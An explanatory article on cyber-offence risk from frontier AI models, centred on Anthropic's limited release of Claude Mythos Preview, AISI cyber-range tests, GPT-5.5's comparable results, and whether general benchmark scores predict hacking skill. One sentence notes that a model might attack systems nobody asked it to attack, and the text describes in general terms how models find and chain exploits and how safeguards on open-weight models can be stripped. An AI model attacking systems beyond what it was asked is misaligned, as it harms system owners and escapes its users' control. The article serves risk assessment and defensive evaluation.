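# Cyber-offence risk from frontier AI models, and when a concern about one model applies to the next

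## What does it mean to call an AI model a cyber-offence risk?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic limited access because, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and without adequate safeguards that skill could make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive.

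Cyber-offence risk is the danger that people will use an AI model to break into computer systems, steal data or disrupt services. (A model may also attack systems that nobody asked it to attack, but that is a problem with the model's behaviour rather than with who uses it.) The danger is fairly new. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years before the evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

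Developers have rarely held back a finished language model. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the previous major case was GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI at first released only a weaker version because it feared the larger ones would greatly increase misinformation. That fear proved exaggerated, which is one reason to examine Anthropic's claims closely.

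Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the announcement, attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the decision. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It had tried the model internally and with a very small outside group, and chose a limited launch after hearing their feedback. So "withheld" is a slightly strong word, and the choice came from a judgement about one model rather than a rule that would automatically cover others.

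Through Project Glasswing, the selected organisations would use Mythos Preview defensively, to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software before models with similar skills became widely available. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

### From a flaw to a break-in

Suppose a freight company lets customers upload shipping forms through its website. A program on the web server opens each form and copies the details into a database, but it mishandles one rare kind of form. This fault is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also cover weak security procedures and internal controls, so a habit of sharing passwords would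 count too.

An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should not allow. Here it might be a specially made form that causes the server to run the sender's commands. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if nobody who could repair the program knows about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. After a fix is published, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it on any machine whose owner has not installed the update. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's own researchers, attributes a large share of real-world harm to these known but unrepaired flaws.

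To break into the freight company, an attacker could find the flaw in the form-reading program, build an exploit for it, and send the form to get into the web server. They could then move through the network, perhaps with a password that an employee left in a file, until they could reach a machine in the accounts department. The goal might be to copy customers' bank details, or to lock the company's records and demand a ransom. Many intruders skip the first stages and log in with a stolen password.

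A model can be strong at one stage of an attack and weak at another. The hardest AISI test that Mythos Preview completed covered many stages in a row, in a simulated corporate network that no earlier model had taken over from start to finish. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A freight company with a competent security team would be harder to attack, but the test could not measure how much harder.

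For the April decision, the most important distinction is between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. According to IEEE, the engineering association, a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, was already good at discovery. Axios reported that it had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. But when Anthropic's researchers asked it to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits.

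That gap should be discounted somewhat, but it is large enough that a difference would remain. The researchers ran the experiment without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines a compromised web page, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When they removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later confirmed in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that exploit-building had worried Anthropic's testers most. Mythos Preview's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack chain was a main reason for the limited release.

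Even so, the new model often found flaws that it could not use. It found many in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, including a number that an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had no working exploit for any of these remotely triggerable flaws, because Linux has several layers of defence. The Linux exploits that did work let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. In the freight company's case, such an exploit would help an intruder only after they had broken in.

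Press reports tend to blur the difference between triggering a flaw and using it to do damage. Axios wrote that Mythos Preview had reproduced vulnerabilities and created proofs-of-concept to exploit them at the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. The figure matches the model's score on CyberGym, a test that gives a model a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger that flaw. Cheng and colleagues state that such a proof-of-concept establishes only that a flaw is real and reachable, and leaves open whether an attacker could do any damage with it. The "thousands of vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's announcement call for the same caution. They are evidence of a remarkable ability to search for flaws, but an attacker could not necessarily use each one to break in.

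### Four quantities that public debate runs together

When people call a model a cyber-offence risk, they may have any of four things in mind:

- its general benchmark score, the result of a test or an index of tests of broad skill in reasoning, coding and knowledge
- its cyber ability, which is how well it performs offensive security tasks when nothing holds it back
- the uplift it gives, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with it than with the means already available
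- the risk it poses, which under NIST's definition depends on how likely a harmful event is and how bad its effects would be

Each step down this list requires information that the item above does not contain. A record test score, at the top, is therefore not enough to conclude that hospitals are about to lose the use of their computers, which is at the bottom.

Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single general score for each model. Mythos Preview scored above the company's earlier trend, though with wide error bars. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to build exploits, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a model that is much better at everything will probably be better at hacking too. But we can't infer from the score how much better it will be,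 or at which stage of an attack. Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws almost everywhere its testers looked but could almost never exploit them by itself, and nobody could have learned that from a single number for general skill. A high score suggests that a model can read the freight company's form-reading program and explain what it does. Whether it would notice the one form the program mishandles, and use it to take control of the server, depends on security-specific skill. Measuring that skill requires testing the model on security tasks with its restrictions off, good tools and a generous computing budget.

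If the model passes, how much uplift its cyber ability provides still depends on who the attacker is, what the target looks like and which tools already exist. If the freight company runs an old version of the program and a working exploit for it has been on the internet for a year, a competent criminal gains almost nothing from the model. A beginner may gain more, since the model can explain how to use the public exploit. If the flaw is a zero-day, the model might save even an expert weeks of work.

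The evidence on this point in April was thin and mixed. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests a great deal of uplift for non-experts, but it is an anecdote about employees of the company that built the model, with no comparison group using an older one. By contrast, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) described work by the security firm AISLE suggesting that free, downloadable models could have detected several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models the relevant code. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another AI security firm, told Nolan that the hard part is locating a weak point among millions of lines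 of code and then verifying that it leads to a real exploit. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought that smaller models might achieve comparable results if used by people with more technical skill and better-designed tools.

These observations are consistent with each other, and suggest that Mythos Preview added less for a skilled team with its own tooling than for a person without the skills or the tooling. They also show how much the measured uplift depends on what the model is compared with. In its tests for biological weapons risk, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were far weaker. The same model would show a smaller uplift against the models already on sale the month before its release. Assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible, requires the second comparison.

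Risk depends on more than uplift. A model might save an attacker weeks of work on the freight company's form-reading program, but the attack might still fail because the company installed the fix that morning, or because a monitoring system flagged a web server opening files in the accounts department. The attacker may also have no access to the model, or may be hindered by the developer's safeguards against misuse (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks). Judging risk therefore requires knowing about safeguards, access and the target's defences, only some of which the developer controls.

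Anthropic's releases show how the mix can change. For Mythos Preview, the company relied on restricted access. It monitored for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, so that its vetted partners could do security work unhindered. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access at this level of ability. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) described it as a version of Mythos with guardrails that make it difficult for hackers to attack networks. The short interval raises the question of how good those guardrails were. Either way, the protection around the technology had changed, and neither a general benchmark score nor a test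 of unrestricted cyber ability would show this.

Developers have far less control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Developers also try to settle some decisions in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger protections.

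### Why defenders want the same model

The people who maintain the form-reading program could use the same skill defensively, by having Mythos Preview find the fault in their code before a criminal did. Even building exploits has a defensive use, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious and deserves attention ahead of others. Training the skill out of a model, or withholding the model from everyone, would therefore also hurt the defenders Anthropic wants to help.

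Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they also became a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves. The precedent is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the forecast comes from a company that sells AI models. They also concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

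The short term is difficult for defenders because finding flaws is now faster than repairing them. Someone must confirm each flaw, report it, write a repair and get every affected user to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. A head start therefore helps defenders only to the extent that they repair flaws before it ends. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic named verification, disclosure and repair as the bottleneck.

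It also matters which defenders get access. The freight company is not a Glasswing partner, so it benefits only if its software supplier is one, and only after installing the update. Nolan reported that some security experts and open-source developers wanted Mythos Preview released to everyone so that every defender could use it. Other critics saw the limited launch as marketing. AISI's independent tests make it hard to dismiss the model's cyber ability as hype, but people can still disagree about uplift and risk. Anthropic has since widened access, adding about 150 organisations in June and opening a three-tier access programme for qualifying security professionals in October.

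The limited launch could only help for a limited time. Graham told Axios in April that other companies would have models with similar powers in six to 18 months, and the same article reported that OpenAI was already finalising one. By September, Anthropic had newer models with stronger cyber abilities than any it had released before. The alarm over Mythos Preview, the special programme and the briefings for government officials had all rested on a judgement about that one model. If a developer judges one model too dangerous to release freely, what follows for the next model that scores equally well?

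## Why do rival models reach the same cyber ability so soon?

About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published test results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company's network.

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. It has about 20 machines spread over four subnets, which are sections of a network partly closed off from each other. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It must explore, find weak points, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a model that gets stuck a third of the way through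 can't show whether it has the skills needed for later steps.

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 then completed the chain in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Anthropic's Logan Graham had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up, but on this test, at least, that estimate was much too long. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* compared his estimate with the new result and concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

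But "three weeks" is misleading too, because it measures the time between two announcements. OpenAI was already finishing its model when Anthropic announced its own. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 April that OpenAI's model, called "Spud" internally, could match Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. Even before that, AI executives and government officials had told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that several companies would soon release models that were very good at hacking. To work out the true lag between one model reaching a level of performance and a later model matching it, an outsider would need to know when each model first reached that level inside its own company.

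The dates show that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.5 in response to the Mythos Preview announcement. The two companies were working in parallel and reached roughly the same level of cyber ability.

### What ten attempts can settle

Ten attempts per model give only an imprecise measure of how close the two models are. For a model that succeeds 3 times in 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For 2 in 10, it runs from about 3% to 56%. Even if both models had a true success rate of 25%, their counts would differ about four times in five, so Mythos Preview's 3 successes against 2 are no reason to rank it higher.

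Similar results from ten attempts each are also weak evidence that the models are equal. A model that succeeds half the time will complete three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six. A model that succeeds only a tenth of the time will complete two or more about one time in four. One model could therefore be several times as reliable as the other, and the results would still not be very surprising. AISI would need roughly 300 attempts by each model to distinguish true success rates of 30% and 20% with reasonable confidence.

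GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps on The Last Ones. This average is more informative than the number of completions because it includes the steps completed in failed attempts. AISI also gives models capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The difference is also smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's own score, which AISI's April post gave as 73% on expert-level tasks. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released publicly in April, scored 48.6%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were much closer to each other than to either of these models, which is the best reason to put them in the same class.

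Rival models still differ in ability and cost, though. The security firm XBOW tested how often models find flaws that are known to be there. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for every one it missed (roughly 92%), and GPT-5.5 about 7.5 (roughly 88%). XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money, so a buyer with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5 despite its lower score.

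The comparison changed again in May, because AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had both failed Cooling Tower, getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network before they reached the industrial equipment. The same post lists 3 completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of the 2 reported earlier, without giving a reason.

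The table shows these results, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed | 95% interval | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | not completed |
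| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 |

Even the intervals for Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint overlap, so completions alone do not prove that Mythos Preview was better. The gap between 16 and 22 steps is stronger evidence. The rise from 3 to 6 completions could also be luck, since two identical models would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. If it was real, a few weeks of further work on one model mattered at least as much as the difference between two companies. A claim that GPT-5.5 "matched Mythos" should therefore specify the checkpoint.

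### Is hacking skill a by-product?

According to The Decoder, AISI came to the view after testing GPT-5.5 that hacking ability increasingly arises as a by-product of general improvements, which is much the same view that Anthropic's researchers hold. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described "similar results to Anthropic" from his company's coding model.

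If the by-product explanation is right, it accounts for the timing. Every leading developer wants a model that can write software and work alone for hours, because customers pay for that. Each developer would then also end up with a model that is good at hacking, whether or not it wanted one.

The explanation is plausible given what The Last Ones requires. A model must make sense of unfamiliar systems, keep track of which password opens which machine, and notice when an approach fails and try another. A programming assistant needs much the same skills to repair a fault in a large piece of software. AISI had found in earlier work on computing budgets that older models stalled on cyber tasks because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. These weaknesses are not specific to security, so a developer who fixed them to help programmers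 would also have made the model more useful to attackers.

There is also some statistical support for the by-product explanation. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the blogger forecastingaifutures read values off Anthropic's graph of general capability and estimated that the company's score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. So the model that was much better at hacking was also much better at nearly everything else. But the graph would look the same if Anthropic had improved its general training and added security exercises at the same time.

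At least one of the two companies had been training for security. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. SecurityBrief Asia also reported the security training. GPT-5.5 followed within about three months. OpenAI probably continued the practice with that model, but this is a guess that the reports don't establish. It matters because AISI's conclusion relies on GPT-5.5 as a second, independent case of hacking skill appearing unplanned. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to look for vulnerabilities, the model isn't a clear example of unplanned skill.

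Some retellings broaden Anthropic's statement about how it trained Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers ruled out only explicit training in building exploits, but the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* claims that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. A model could do thousands of exercises in finding and repairing bugs, many of them security bugs, without anyone setting out to teach it to attack.

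While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber abilities, that is, to lower them without lowering the rest. The finished model did better than Opus 4.6 across a range of general benchmarks, and The Decoder described a big leap in coding. The public results don't show how much the effort achieved, because they include no Opus 4.7 trained in the normal way for comparison. They might suggest that a model can get better at coding without getting better at hacking, but Opus 4.7 was less capable in general than Mythos Preview, so it would probably have scored lower than that model on hacking even without the effort. Even if the effort worked, the by-product explanation could still be right, because deliberate training can reduce a skill that arose unplanned.

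General improvement probably explains most of the gain in cyber ability. The older models' weaknesses were general, and progress on long software tasks has been about as fast as progress on cyber tasks. Security-specific training may well have helped too, especially in finding and exploiting individual flaws, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

A controlled experiment could settle whether cyber ability is a by-product of training in coding and reasoning. A developer would copy a partly trained model and give both copies the same further training in those skills, but add security exercises for only one. It would then test both on security tasks that neither had seen. Similar scores would support the by-product explanation, while a much lower score for the copy without security exercises would count against it.

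Disclosure would provide weaker evidence with less effort. If developers published how much security material they train on, outsiders could check whether, among models with equal coding scores, those trained on more of it were better at hacking. A third company's model that finished The Last Ones without being trained on such material would also be useful evidence.

If hacking ability develops with general skill, a concern about Mythos Preview is a reason to test every model of similar general ability, whatever its developer intended. If hacking ability depends heavily on training with security exercises, a developer could postpone the problem by leaving them out, and outsiders could learn something about the risk from its choice of training material.

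### What the leading developers share

Hacking ability may be a by-product of general skill, and two companies reached the same general skill at about the same time partly because they build models in much the same way. They train a large network to predict text, then reward it for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Researchers move between companies and read many of the same papers.

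Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview to its human researchers and said the details were too sensitive to publish. If those advances had been both decisive and unique to Anthropic, OpenAI should have needed longer to match the model's cyber ability. The writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend in general capability but was not an acceleration once other companies' models were included, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*. On that reading, the jump looked so sudden partly because people were comparing Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models.

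A second common factor is the amount of computing a model can use while it works on a task. Evaluators usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model with a large token budget can try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower tasks, about 8% of solutions appeared only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Models need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one would take billions.

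Every large developer can buy this kind of computing, so none can keep it as a private advantage. But it is not enough by itself, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the same 100 million tokens per attempt as Mythos Preview and neither completed the range. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared successive models at matched budgets and found that newer ones generally achieved more when the budget was large. Two rival models can therefore reach the same cyber ability within weeks of each other if both have only recently become able to make use of a long attempt.

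In the same comparison, extra computing improved results in software engineering and mathematics as well as hacking, but on a medical benchmark every model levelled off early. AISI interprets this to mean that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. It can run code it has written, for example, or see whether an exploit opens the machine. If AISI is right, hacking is among the tasks that developers are already improving fastest, which would fit the by-product explanation.

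Rivals also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Developers now know that a language model can take over a simulated corporate network, and roughly how large a budget it needs, so they can invest in the same ability with much less fear that the effort will fail. This cannot explain GPT-5.5's ability, because OpenAI had nearly finished that model by April, but it should help later developers. Some followers also train on a leading model's outputs, which Just Security gives as part of the reason Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American ones within months.

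Catching up can take little once people know the method, as happened with GPT-2. OpenAI held back the larger versions in February 2019 for fear of spam, impersonation and fake news, then released them in stages. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. They had followed OpenAI's description of its method and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

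That is a reason not to assume that a second capable model means a disaster. But the comparison is limited, because two graduates could not have paid to train a rival to Mythos Preview, and a working exploit does more definite damage than a paragraph of convincing nonsense.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The lag between rivals also depends on how fast the whole field is moving. AISI tracks this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would take, which it records or estimates for each task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

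In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, which is a little under threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a later comparison with downloadable models, AISI called their jumps some of the largest it had observed since testing began.

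AISI said it was unclear whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an isolated break. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Because the models solved nearly everything, the results can show that their horizons are long but not how long. The February estimate is more robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for general software tasks using data from METR, a research non-profit.

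The measured pace of progress also depends partly on how many tokens AISI allows per task. It allowed only 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones. When it recalculated in the summer with 50 million, the time horizon of frontier models rose from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend became about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

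When ability grows quickly, even a large difference between models amounts to a short delay. If task length doubles every eight months, a company whose model can handle tasks only half as long as the leader's is eight months behind. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the February rate, the same company is 4.7 months behind. At that rate, Graham's estimate of a six-to-18-month lead implies a model that can handle tasks about 2.4 to 14 times as long as its rivals can. AISI's narrow tasks might not have revealed a gap that large, because both models solved almost all of the longest ones. But on The Last Ones, which was harder, the two models completed about the same number of steps on average.

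## Can general benchmark scores predict cyber ability?

Developers publish a long table of general benchmark scores with almost every new model, but thorough tests of hacking skill are much rarer. If hacking skill mostly grows along with general skill, the common scores could stand in for the rare ones. The simplest way to make such a prediction is with a straight line:

C = a + bG + e

Here C is a model's score on a cyber test and G is its general score. The slope b is how much higher C usually is for each extra point of G, and a sets the height of the line. The residual e is the part of C that G does not explain, such as the effect of extra security training or luck in the test. If e is small for every model, a general score is enough to estimate cyber ability. If e is often large, a model with ordinary general scores may be excellent at hacking, and one with very high general scores may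 be poor at it.

### The case for prediction

The best evidence that general benchmark scores can predict cyber ability comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 across pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch did not include cybersecurity as a field, but if mathematics scores are a fair guide to coding scores, general scores are probably at least some guide to cybersecurity scores too.

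Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The median correlation between the index and the individual benchmarks was 0.90, though some of that agreement is automatic because Epoch computes the index from those same benchmarks. Even so, the correlation was only 0.46 for the benchmark that fitted worst, so the index can be a poor guide to a particular skill. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks, and Epoch's *Included benchmarks* lists two hacking tests among them, Cybench and ExploitBench. Using the index to predict ExploitBench results is therefore slightly circular, because those results help determine the index.

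Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different tests move together. A single underlying ability may drive them all, so that a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Past scores would look much the same either way. But if the abilities are separate, general scores will predict the next model's cyber ability only if developers keep improving security skills in step with the rest.

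Epoch found a hint that the abilities are partly separate. A single general factor accounted for about half the variation in scores. In the remaining variation, Anthropic's models tended to do well at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches the company's focus on coding. This pattern was only borderline significant, so it is modest evidence that a developer's priorities shape which skills its models have.

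### Why the line fails among close rivals

One caveat to Epoch's correlations is that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate more strongly, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, taller children read better across a whole school, since height and reading ability both increase with age, but height is nearly useless for picking out the good readers within one class.

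Statisticians call this problem range restriction, and a formula gives its size:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In the formula, r is the correlation between G and C among all models, and r' is the correlation within a smaller group, such as the leading models of one spring. The ratio u is the standard deviation of G in that group divided by the standard deviation of G among all models.

We can derive the formula by scaling C so that its variance among all models is 1. The general score, G, then accounts for r² of that variance and the residual for the other 1 − r². In the smaller group, G's part shrinks to r²u², because variance is proportional to the square of the spread, while the residual part stays the same size. The squared correlation is G's part divided by the new total, and r' is its square root.

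Suppose the correlation between general and cyber scores is 0.9 among all models, and the general scores of the close rivals are only 0.3 times as spread out. The numerator is then 0.27 and the denominator is the square root of 0.19 + 0.073, or about 0.51, so r' is about 0.53. The general score explains 81% of the variation in cyber scores among all models, but only 28% among the close rivals.

A ratio of 0.3 is not extreme. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, gives Opus 4.6 an index score of 155 and estimates Mythos Preview's at 160 to 161.5, a gap of five or six points. Mythos Preview is about 30 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The initial correlation of 0.9 may also be too high. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and starting from that figure, the same calculation gives about 0.31, though the formula applies only roughly to rank correlations.

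The formula assumes that the slope and the size of the residuals are the same in both groups. If only some developers have recently begun to train for security, recent models will be more scattered around the line and r' will be even lower.

This is a serious limitation because developers and governments nearly always have to compare closely matched models. A correlation of 0.9 across several years mostly reflects the already known fact that models from 2026 hack better than models from 2023.

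Correlations from a handful of models are also unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether AI agents can recognise unsafe behaviour. One measure from these tests had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among twenty. Studies of cyber ability often cover no more than nine or ten models, so a strong correlation in one of them could also disappear when more models are tested.

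The choice of cyber test also matters. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models and found that the scores depended on how the testers processed and graded the answers. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for leading models on general computer-security questions. But on a specialised standard for industrial systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, so a model could do well on them without being able to break into anything. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that a newer, generally stronger model will be better at every part of security.

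### How small gains become jumps

Even with a high correlation, a straight line would predict many cyber scores poorly, because they count only complete attacks. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Suppose a model must succeed at every step, and success at one step does not affect its chances at the next. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole chain in 19% of attempts (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it will complete 52%. A gain of three percentage points, which might look minor in a table of general scores, nearly triples the number of complete attacks. A much bigger gain lower down the scale, from 80% to 90% per step, raises the completion rate only from almost zero to about 3%.

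A score that counts only complete attacks will therefore stay near zero for a long time while general ability rises, and then climb steeply. Results on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks from the security firm Irregular, show the flat part. When Google released Gemini 3, its results table showed the model leading on nineteen varied benchmarks. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gathers results in which Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none of Irregular's tasks, while Mythos Preview completed 29.2%. Because Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored zero, their scores don't show which was closer to succeeding, or how close it was.

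The calculation leaves out several things about real attacks. Steps differ in difficulty, so one step that a model can't manage will stop nearly every attempt, however reliable the model is at the others. Successes are also linked, since a model that understands the network early on will probably do well later too. It will then complete the chain more often than the calculation predicts. And a model can notice a failure and retry, so its reliability at each step depends partly on its computing budget.

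AISI's results allow a rough check. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averages 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, should finish about 2 attempts in 10. A model that averages 22, like the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, should finish between 4 and 5. Opus 4.6 actually finished none, though it completed 28 steps in its best attempt, and the Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 3. Both shortfalls are small enough to be luck, but they also fit the last steps being harder than the first.

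### Exploiting 41 flaws in a browser engine

A test that records partial progress can show where in an attack a model gets stuck. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the program code in web pages, and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit.

In May, Anthropic publicised that Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on 21 of 41 V8 flaws. That result comes from ExploitBench, so it is not a second, independent confirmation. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic tested its own models and the benchmark's creators then verified the results and transcripts.

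ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 abilities, grouped in five tiers. An attacker would go through the tiers in this order:

- tier 5: reach the faulty code
- tier 4: trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the program
- tier 3: read and write memory in a controlled way, but only inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area that limits the damage from such flaws
- tier 2: read or write memory outside the sandbox, or find out where the program keeps things there
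- tier 1: take control of the program, up to running any code the attacker chooses (full code execution)

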